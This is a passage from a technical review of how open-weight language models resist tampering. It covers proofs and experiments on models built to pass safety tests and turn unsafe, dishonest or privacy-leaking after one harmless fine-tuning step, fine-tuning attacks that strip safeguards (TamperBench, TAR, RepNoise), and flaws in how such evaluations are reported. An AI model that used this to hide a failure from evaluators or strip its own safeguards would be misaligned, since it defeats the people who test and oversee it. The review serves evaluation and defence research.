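In their second theorem, Bakman and colleagues prove that a single update step can make a network with $h$ hidden units produce up to $h - 1$ chosen forbidden pairs. The amount of hidden misalignment that a network can contain therefore grows linearly with its width.

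A third hidden unit in the cancelling network makes the pattern visible. Let the units compute $x_1 - k_2x_2 - k_3x_3$, $k_2x_2$ and $k_3x_3$, and let the output again be their sum. After a step on the input (1, 0, 0), with the same correct output and step size, the network returns

$$0.9601x_1 + 0.01k_2x_2 + 0.01k_3x_3.$$

In the general proof, each forbidden pair adds one linear equation, and each extra unit of width adds one coefficient that the builder can set to solve these equations. The prompts must also differ enough in their internal representations, so the number of features entering the last two layers has to grow with the width.

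The theorem shows how much misalignment a builder could put into a wide model, but it doesn't estimate how much a typical one contains. The number of pairs is also a crude measure of harm, because one forbidden answer with usable instructions for a weapon could do more harm than a thousand mild insults.

### The conditions behind the theorems

The proofs assume squared loss and a plain gradient descent step that updates only the last two layers, which have no nonlinear function between them. Bakman and colleagues expect the construction to work for many other differentiable losses, but they don't prove it.

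The theorems require some non-degeneracy conditions. The model must make an error on the training data, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the step does nothing. The first theorem also requires that $\bar{x}$ and $x_0$ not be orthogonal and that their hidden versions not be parallel. The second adds similar conditions for several prompts at once.

The argument assumes that a robust model exists. The claim that static alignment doesn't imply robustness holds without this assumption, because an aligned model that isn't robust is enough as a counterexample. The assumption matters more for the claim about black-box tests, because if no model were robust for a given forbidden set and dataset, an evaluator could answer "not robust" every time and always be right.

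The proof also replaces the original model with a simpler network that approximates it as closely as desired. The twins match each other exactly but match the original only approximately. The theorems therefore don't show that someone could rearrange a particular language model's existing weights to produce any chosen failure.

### Equivalent weights in real language models

Language models do contain pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. Nearly all of them use attention, which controls how much the model draws on other tokens when it processes each token. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change any prediction. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, identifies similar pairs elsewhere in attention and in some other types of layer.

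The more general change, which uses any invertible matrix and its inverse, is also possible inside attention (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). Some models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, which rules out many of these changes for the query and key matrices. But they remain possible for the value and output matrices (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*).

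Researchers knew about rescaling's effect on training well before they applied that knowledge to safety. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used rescaling to change measures of flatness without changing a network's outputs. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes Path-SGD, a 2015 method, as an attempt to remove the effect of rescaling on gradient descent.

Modern optimizers don't remove it either. Kim proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion, keeps rescaled twins equivalent if they share a learning rate. Adam's step depends little on the size of the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1, its first step moves every weight by about 0.1. This takes the multipliers of the three small networks from 1 to 0.81, 0 and about −9. The last is much less extreme than −99, but the three multipliers still differ.

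To test this on a real model, Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, and compared it with a rebalanced copy. Rebalancing gives the two matrices of each pair equal size without changing the outputs. After 200 fine-tuning updates, the rescaled model and the rebalanced copy had different most probable next tokens at 7.3% of positions in held-out text. When Kim rebalanced both the original and the rescaled model before training, the two runs were identical.

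In another experiment, Kim rescaled a model with 124 million weights partway through its training. Immediately afterwards, its loss differed from the control's by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, its perplexity was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the control. Kim measured general performance, not refusals, so these results show that twins diverge in ordinary training, but not that they become unsafe.

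*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) also considers rescaling as a defence, to hinder fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues used a related change to question existing defences.

### Language models built to fail after one step

The fragile Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct described earlier passed safety tests, then failed after one update. Bakman and colleagues also built a fragile version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. For both models, the update was one gradient step of size $10^{-4}$ on 32 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

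They then tried the same step on other Alpaca instructions, on instructions from another collection, Dolly, and on GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests that they had not used to build the fragile models.

| Model | Before | Original Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
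|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fragile Llama | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Llama scored almost as well as the ordinary one, and the fragile Mistral scored better than the ordinary one. A customer using this test to choose between the two Mistrals would have picked the fragile one.

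The failure carried over well to new Alpaca examples and mostly to Dolly, but hardly at all to GSM8K. With a larger step, it also appeared on GSM8K. For a fragile Llama built with a step size of $10^{-3}$, GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the answers at 4.85 out of 5 after one step of that size on GSM8K, nearly the same as the 4.87 after Alpaca. The ordinary Llama scored 1.08 after the same GSM8K step. If a dataset looks harmless at one step size, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will be harmless at another.

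At a step size of $10^{-5}$, the attempt to hide the failure didn't work. Only 54% of the fragile Llama's AdvBench answers were safe before the update and 53% after it, so an ordinary safety test would have caught the problem. A step this small barely changes the weights, which makes it hard to train the model to behave differently before and after the update.

Other kinds of behaviour could change as abruptly. Another fragile Llama, built to become dishonest, answered 55% of a set of trivia questions correctly before the Alpaca step and 6% after it, but 53% after a step on Dolly. In a privacy test, a fragile Llama had to withhold facts about invented authors. Its score for revealing them rose from 0 to 1 after a step on Alpaca or Dolly and stayed at 0 after GSM8K. Its answers about real authors were as good after the Alpaca step as before, so the update had not simply damaged the model.

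### Whether larger models can hide more

To test the second theorem, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with low-rank adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16, where a higher rank means more trainable weights. The model had to hide random sequences of tokens, giving each a probability of at most 0.1 before one training step on Alpaca and at least 0.9 after it. The largest number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank.

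This fits the theorem, but it is indirect evidence about larger models, because the base model was the same size throughout and adapter rank isn't the same as the width in the proof. The experiment also measured how much the researchers could deliberately store in the model, so it isn't evidence that a larger model is more likely to hide something by accident.

### How far the results apply

The theorems prove that fragile twins exist, and the experiments show that people can build fragile language models, but neither shows how often ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues leave that question open, though they think milder versions might arise naturally, such as a model that becomes unsafe after several harmless updates.

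*Watch your steps* (2025) found that an adversary can create models that seem harmless until users fine-tune them. That is reason enough for concern for anyone who downloads a model from an unfamiliar publisher.

These experiments don't fully match the theory, because the fragile and ordinary language models scored differently before the update and so aren't functionally identical. A sufficiently thorough black-box test might therefore find prompts on which they differ. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to behave well on every item in any fixed benchmark. The model has enough capacity to do this and still contain the hidden failure.

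That reply doesn't cover a private benchmark or prompts that an evaluator writes after receiving the model. But new prompts would help only if the model's current answers contained some sign of its fragility. The fragile models had already done well on AdvBench, which wasn't used to build them, so similar new requests would probably not have revealed their fragility.

Extreme rescaling seems unlikely to arise by accident. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers in many simple networks. In the two-weight network, this difference is $w_1^2 - w_2^2$, which is 0 for (1, 1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01). Such training therefore can't reach (100, 0.01) if it starts with two small weights.

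Language models don't follow this rule exactly, partly because developers train them with other optimizers. In Pythia 410M, a small research model, Kim found that the query and key matrices had come to differ in size by a factor of up to about 6. The same ratio in the two-weight network would give a multiplier of 0.94 after the training step, compared with 0.98 for equal weights. In a separate audit of eight public models, Kim found paired matrices that differed in size by less than a factor of 1.5.

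These figures suggest that a case like (100, 0.01) is unlikely to arise by accident. They are weaker evidence against fragility in general, because training, not rescaling, produced the fragile language models.

### What access to the weights could add

Someone who can see the weights of the two-weight network can distinguish (1, 1) from (100, 0.01). In a larger model, an evaluator can look for extreme imbalances in size between paired matrices. A customer can also rebalance the model before fine-tuning it, which turns (100, 0.01) back into (1, 1) without changing any output.

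Rebalancing doesn't undo every function-preserving change. Rescaling the two layers of the cancelling network with $k = 100$ to equal size still leaves large terms that cancel in its hidden units. The same training step then changes its output on the training input (1, 0) from 1 to about −1, whereas the ordinary network's output after that step is 0.98. A model with equal matrix sizes can therefore still respond abnormally to training.

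### What gradients could add

Gradients reveal how an update will begin. For a small step, the change in a model's output on a prompt $x_0$ is approximately

$$-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta f(x_0)^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

For the network with weights (100, 0.01), this estimate gives a change of about −100 and correctly predicts a multiplier of −99. For the network with weights (1, 1), it gives a change of −0.02. An evaluator can compute the estimate without applying the update, but needs to know the training data and which prompts to check.

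The raw size of a component's gradient is a poor guide to how much that component matters in a model. Kim proves that rescaling a model can put its components in any order of gradient size. In one test, Kim took two equivalent versions of a text classifier and removed the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients from each. The two sets of removed heads differed by only four heads, but one reduced model was right 95% of the time and the other 51%.

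Kim recommends either balancing the weights before measuring gradients or using a measure that rescaling can't affect. The second option would not reveal the danger of an update, though, because it would give (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) the same value. The evaluator should measure gradients at the weights from which training will start. If the evaluator balances the weights first, the customer has to start training from the balanced weights.

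The effects of a longer training run are harder to predict from its first gradient. Guo and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted relatively little with the model's safety training. Full fine-tuning on them still raised the attack success rate above 52%. Examples with more conflict did more damage, so gradient conflict partly predicts the damage, but low conflict does not show that a dataset is safe.

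### What training history could add

A developer who kept the starting weights, the data and the training settings can repeat part of the training and check whether it leads to the released model. This could expose an unexplained edit, including a rescaling. It would not show that the recorded training was harmless, because someone might have designed that training to produce a fragile model.

An evaluator who has only the starting model for comparison can still examine how the update changed the weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried this on small models, some of which had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. A language model was given a one-page summary of each weight change and flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with backdoors. It found none of the backdoors in low-rank adapters, and Bulut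 couldn't show that it did better than a short script given the same summary.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a similar comparison can often recover part of the secret phrase. But an attacker who knows about the test can hide the phrase from it without weakening the backdoor. Both methods also need a trusted model for comparison and test for behaviour that depends on a prompt. A failure that appears only after an update might leave different traces in the weights.

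## Testing by applying the updates

The most direct way to find out whether a model stays safe after an update is to update a copy and test it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that tests of inputs and outputs can't assess the risks of modifying an open-weight model, while full access to the model allows more rigorous estimates of the worst case.

### How a trial works

The evaluator first measures the original model's harmfulness and utility. In each trial, the evaluator copies the model, applies one update from $U$ to the copy, and repeats both measurements. If the update is fine-tuning, the evaluator chooses a dataset, a step size, a number of steps, several other settings, and a random seed, which determines the order of the examples. After many trials with different choices, the evaluator discards the copies that have lost too much utility and reports the most harmful of the rest.

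Let $h(u)$ and $q(u)$ be the model's harmfulness and utility after the update $u$, and let $q_0$ be its original utility. If the evaluator disregards copies that have lost more than 10% of their utility, the worst case is

$$H^* = \max\{h(u) : u \in U,\; q(u) \ge 0.9\,q_0\}.$$

After $n$ trials, the evaluator knows only the highest harmfulness found so far:

$$\hat{H}_n = \max\{h(u_i) : i \le n,\; q(u_i) \ge 0.9\,q_0\} \le H^*.$$

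The inequality holds because every update tried belongs to $U$. The result is therefore a lower bound on the greatest harm possible within $U$. If the result is 0.8, at least one update in $U$ does that much harm. A result of 0.1 doesn't rule out much greater harm from an update in $U$ that wasn't tried.

Suppose 2% of the settings in $U$ would break a safeguard. An attacker needs to find only one of them. An evaluator who tries 40 settings at random has a $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, chance of missing them all, and would need 149 trials to bring that chance below 5%. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings will often do better, but this isn't guaranteed.

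Measurement error can instead make the reported figure too high. Suppose 40 copies all have a true harmfulness of 0.50, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 0.56 on average, because the highest score is likely to be one with a large upward error. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the highest-scoring copy again on new prompts.

The timing of the measurements also matters. The fragile Llama model described earlier was less safe after one step of harmless training than after 100, so a test only at the end of the run would have missed the point where it was least safe. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and summarizes resistance in a single score. The score is useful for comparing models, but a report should still include the lowest safety result.

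### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a test suite that applies this procedure on a large scale. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The suite includes nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on ordinary text, six train it on harmful examples in various forms, and one alters its internal signals without changing its weights.

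A search program ran 40 trials for each pair of model and training method, or 6,720 in total. It varied settings such as the step size and the number of steps (up to 1,024), using earlier results to choose the next settings. The attack on internal signals required too much computation for this search, so it ran with one fixed configuration.

An automatic judge scored the answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Utility was the score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. The cap allowed utility to fall by 10% of its starting value, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

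Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Ordinary text did less damage than harmful examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the worst scores averaged 0.35 for the two methods that use ordinary text and 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

A high score after tampering doesn't always mean that tampering removed a safeguard. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, and some of the 21 models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A lower score can also come from poorer answers rather than a stronger safeguard. The base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version with 8 billion. They refused at similar rates (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

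The scores also depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their main results. When they used a smaller model trained for the task, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The main patterns held, but scores from the two judges aren't comparable.

All these figures are lower bounds, and a wider search can raise them. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 70 trials with a small set of harmful examples reached a score of about 0.63, and another 70 with a larger set reached about 0.7.

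### The utility cap and larger models

Without the cap, the search tends to select badly damaged models. The most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The search program maximized harmfulness alone, and Hossain and colleagues applied the cap afterwards. Some of the 40 trials probably tested settings that ruined the model, so a search that applied the cap from the start might have found more harmful results within the cap.

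The cap is also imprecise. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, nearly half of the 4.5-point drop the cap allows, so a copy close to the cap can pass or fail by chance.

Changes in MMLU-Pro scores also reflect changes in some abilities better than others. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one coding test each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. Evaluators worried about biological weapons should therefore measure biology skills directly.

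Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search, with 30 trials per attack, on two larger models. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. A second attack on Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, almost the same as for the smaller model. These results don't suggest that larger models are more robust, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

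### Defences under weak and strong attacks

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models with 8 billion weights each and attacked the defended models. No defence resisted all the attacks while preserving utility. With four of the seven, average harmfulness under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, which is worse than guessing among the ten options. The defended models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Because the cap is relative to the defended model's own score, a model can stay within it after an attack without being useful. A report therefore also has to compare the defended model with the undefended one.

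The defences ran with their developers' default settings, which may not have suited these models. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two of them against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, whether or not its defence had been tuned.

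Booster's results could support a claim of robustness to short training runs with a little harmful data mixed in, which is a realistic worry for a company that offers fine-tuning. They would be badly misleading as evidence of robustness to people who download the weights.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is one of the best-known attempts to build a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues adapted adversarial training, which can train a network to withstand changes to a picture. TAR trains a model to withstand attacks on its weights instead.

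The method starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses knowledge about biological weapons. It then repeats the following procedure, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Make copies of the model and fine-tune each of them as an attacker might, for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copies are, and compute the gradient of that measure at their weights.
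3. Apply this gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a$ is a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the attacked copy is, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ measures damage to harmless abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. Working out exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the result of a whole attack is very expensive. TAR avoids this by treating the change made by the attack as fixed, which is why it can apply the copy's gradient directly to the original.

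The training objective that Mądry and colleagues used for images uses the most damaging permitted change, whereas TAR's uses an average over attacks sampled from a chosen collection. Even if TAR's training succeeds completely, the model resists those attacks on average, so any resistance to other attacks has to come from generalization.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was important. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell. They got better results by training the attacked copies to be uncertain, spreading their probability over many possible next tokens.

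"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the biology version of TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most 500 steps long. The measure was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge. General knowledge means accuracy on MMLU without the related subjects.

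| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR looked far more resistant than RMU, but it considerably reduced the model's general knowledge. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals gained much less resistance. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

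Tamirisa and colleagues reported that resistance varied for low-rank fine-tuning and for some step sizes outside the range used in training. They also added some of the 26 attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR, so the attacks were not a fully independent test of the final version.

TamperBench's results for TAR are less favourable. The version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the score rose to 24% when a language model graded them.

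### What changed when outsiders repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. They tested the models released by the defences' developers, mostly with the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defences could resist.

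Repeating the same attack was sometimes enough to break the defence. The original test of RepNoise used the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they took three attacks that had reportedly failed or only partly succeeded and ran each five times. At least one run of each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 60%.

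The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but a single run had given a poor idea of the worst case. If an attack works one time in three, an attacker who tries it five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small changes to the software or the training schedule also made attacks on TAR succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that the defence works largely by making the first few training steps unstable. If so, its apparent strength depends on whether the attacker's training method can tolerate that instability.

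Another change involved no training. An early version of TAR scored close to 25% on WMDP-Bio when the evaluators took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose above 45%. The model still had knowledge that the original test had not detected. A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

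Training on unrelated material also provided evidence that the knowledge remained. Fine-tuning TAR on data it was supposed to retain, which contained none of the suppressed knowledge, largely restored its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. A customer with no interest in weapons could therefore bring back the suppressed behaviour by accident.

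Qi and colleagues also criticized how the original paper reported its results. At the time, it listed 28 attacks and gave their average as the main result. Twenty of the 28 used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which largely broke the defence. An average can hide such a failure. For example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be just under 30%. The defence would look successful, even though an attacker could use one of the two attacks that work.

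A limited claim is still useful if the defence reliably withstands a stated set of attacks for a stated time. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe, which is rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Varying the step size

Rosati and colleagues used the step-size test described earlier to evaluate ten existing defences, including TAR, and their own, SpecDef. Training stopped when a model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio, or after 510 steps. The table gives results averaged over three runs for an undefended model and four of the defences.

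| Model | Accuracy before training | Smallest step size | Ten times larger | Thirty times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 23 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56% after 510) | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31% after 510) | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Filtered training data | 41% | Not tested | Not reached (48% after 510) | 126 steps |

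TAR seems almost immune at the smallest step size, where eight of the nine defences tested ended below 60% on average. At the largest step size, all ten defences failed within 126 steps on average.

At the middle step size, TAR lasted about three times as long as ELM, another method for suppressing knowledge, even though ELM started with lower accuracy. The defence in the last row, which removed hazardous material from the data before training, lasted longest. But it used a different model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

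### Claimed resistance and independent findings

The same gap appears across the field. As mentioned earlier, developers often claim that their defences resist thousands of harmful examples or more, but the best defence withstood several hundred training steps in outside tests (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, an earlier talk by Casper (2025), put the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

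The first comparison mixes training steps with examples. Hossain and colleagues quote both figures in steps, but the review states the claims in examples. A step usually uses many examples. With 32 per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps, so some of the gap may disappear when examples are converted to steps.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but runs of 1,000 steps broke it. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

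Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning can also fail against edits that involve no training.

Developers of leading open-weight models have seldom published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers thoroughly test what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

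### Predicting resistance to new prompts

Tampering tests may also be useful for models whose weights stay private. An evaluator can try only the prompt-based attacks that people have already invented, and users will keep inventing more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tampering could stand in for the attacks an evaluator hasn't thought of.

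They applied both kinds of attack to models trained to suppress hazardous knowledge, and released 64 of these models. The success of tampering attacks helped predict the success of prompt-based attacks left out of the analysis. The predictions were conservative, since they usually overstated what the prompts could achieve.

This makes tampering tests useful as a warning. If a little fine-tuning brings suppressed knowledge back, the knowledge is still in the model, and a prompt may be able to bring it out too. The "unseen" attacks in the study were existing methods that the researchers had held back, so the finding might not hold for a new kind of prompt. The evidence is also about suppressed knowledge and may not apply to refusals. A good result in a tampering test therefore doesn't replace testing with prompts.

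### A checklist for reports

A reader needs the following information to judge a test of robustness to updates. The right-hand column lists signs that a test was too weak to support a strong claim.

| What the report must state | Sign of a weak test |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, the update set $U$ and the attacker's budget | The report calls the model "tamper-resistant" without naming any updates |
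| The settings searched, their ranges and the number of trials | The evaluator tried only one step size, or the worst result came from the edge of the range |
| The number of repeats with different random seeds | Each attack ran once, or always with the examples in the same order |
| The results of the same updates on an undefended model | The attacks also fail on the undefended model |
| The worst result, with the average beside it | The report gives only an average over many similar attacks |
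| The harm measure, the judge, the prompt formats, and separate figures for refusals and answer quality | The conclusion depends on one question format or on one score near the level of guessing |
| Utility before the defence, after the defence and after each update, with any cap | The defence had already ruined the model, or the report doesn't say how it counts ruined copies |
| The points during training at which the evaluator measured harm | The evaluator measured harm only at the end |
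| The number of steps, the examples per step and the computing time | The report compares examples in one test with steps in another |
| Who designed the attacks, and whether they knew how the defence works | The developers used only attacks that they had also used to build the defence |
| The kinds of update left out | The evaluator tried only fine-tuning, but the claim covers any change to the weights |

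## Proving a bound on what updates can do

An evaluator can test only some updates, and an untested one may do more harm. A certificate, meaning a proved lower bound on recovery time, would cover every attack in a stated family. Several attempts to prove such a bound use the curvature of the loss, because gradient descent must take small steps where the loss is sharply curved. None of the results below gives a useful certificate against an attacker who can modify the weights before training.

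### Why curvature limits the step size

For a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}L\theta^2$, the curvature is $L$ everywhere, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta L$. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if $\eta$ is below $2/L$, and a larger step moves it further away each time. With $\eta = 1/L$, it reaches the minimum in one step, however large $L$ is.

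Curvature slows training when it differs between directions. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Lx^2 + y^2)$. The steep direction $x$ limits the step size to about $1/L$, and each step of that size multiplies $y$ by $1 - 1/L$. Starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, gradient descent needs 22 steps to reduce $y$ to 0.1 if $L = 10$, and 23,025 steps if $L = 10{,}000$.

For losses in general, $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Rosati and colleagues, in the February 2026 paper on convergence-rate control, build their defence on two classical results. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Gradient descent with step size $1/L$ finds a point where the gradient has length at most $\epsilon$ within

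$$k = \frac{L^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a faster method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov brings it within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. Multiplying $L$ by 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100.

Neither formula can serve as a certificate, because each gives a number of steps that is always enough, and a certificate needs a number that is never enough. No method that uses only gradients has a better general rate than Nesterov's, but this limit applies to the hardest losses with a given $L$, and a particular loss may be much easier. In the example with $L = 10{,}000$, the loss at $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ is 5,000.5, and a single step of size $1/L$ takes $x$ to zero and reduces the loss to about 0.5.

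The formulas also contain the distance $D$, so a defender could try to increase that instead. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because pre-trained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks. They also reject trapping training in a poor local minimum, since such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find and easy to escape with a little noise. This leaves curvature as the property for a defender to change.

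### Immunization by condition number

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to define an immunized model. The condition number $\kappa$ of a Hessian is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In the example above, $\kappa$ equals $L$.

Their attacker leaves the model's feature extractor alone and trains only a linear layer on top of it. If the extractor is itself linear, with matrix $E$, and the loss is squared error, the Hessian is proportional to $E^\top K E$. The matrix $K$ records how strongly the features in the training data vary, and together with which others. Let $\kappa_H(E)$ be the condition number for the harmful task and $\kappa_P(E)$ the one for a harmless task. The model is immunized if

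$$\kappa_H(E) \gg \kappa_H(I) \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa_P(E) \le \kappa_P(I),$$

and if it still performs well on the harmless task. The identity matrix $I$ stands for training directly on the inputs, with no extractor.

An example with two features shows how one extractor can lower the condition number for harmless data and raise it for harmful data. Suppose $K$ is diagonal, with entries (100, 1) for the harmless data and (1, 100) for the harmful data, so both condition numbers start at 100. An extractor that multiplies the first feature by 0.1 changes the Hessian's diagonal entries to (1, 1) for the harmless data and (0.01, 100) for the harmful data. The harmless condition number falls to 1, and the harmful one rises to 10,000.

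If the two datasets have the same $K$, their condition numbers are always equal and immunization is impossible. Immunization can still work when the datasets vary along the same directions in the same order of strength, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that it always fails in this case. For example, with entries (100, 1) for the harmless data and (2, 1) for the harmful data, the same extractor lowers the harmless condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50.

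Zheng and colleagues also give a training method that pushes the two condition numbers apart. They prove that small steps on each of its two penalty terms move the corresponding condition number in the intended direction. The method also worked on two kinds of deep image classifier, though the theory doesn't cover them.

### Steep gradients and plateaus

In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, objected that a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning. The rate behind the definition is

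$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum. A large $\kappa$ makes the right-hand side fall slowly, but the left-hand side can fall much faster. The start at $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ is such a case. The condition number is 10,000, but the loss is so steep there that one step removes nearly all of it.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a bound in the direction that a certificate needs. For $\kappa > 2$ and any stable step size $\eta$ that is not extremely small, the loss above its minimum $\mathcal{L}^*$ after $T$ steps is at least

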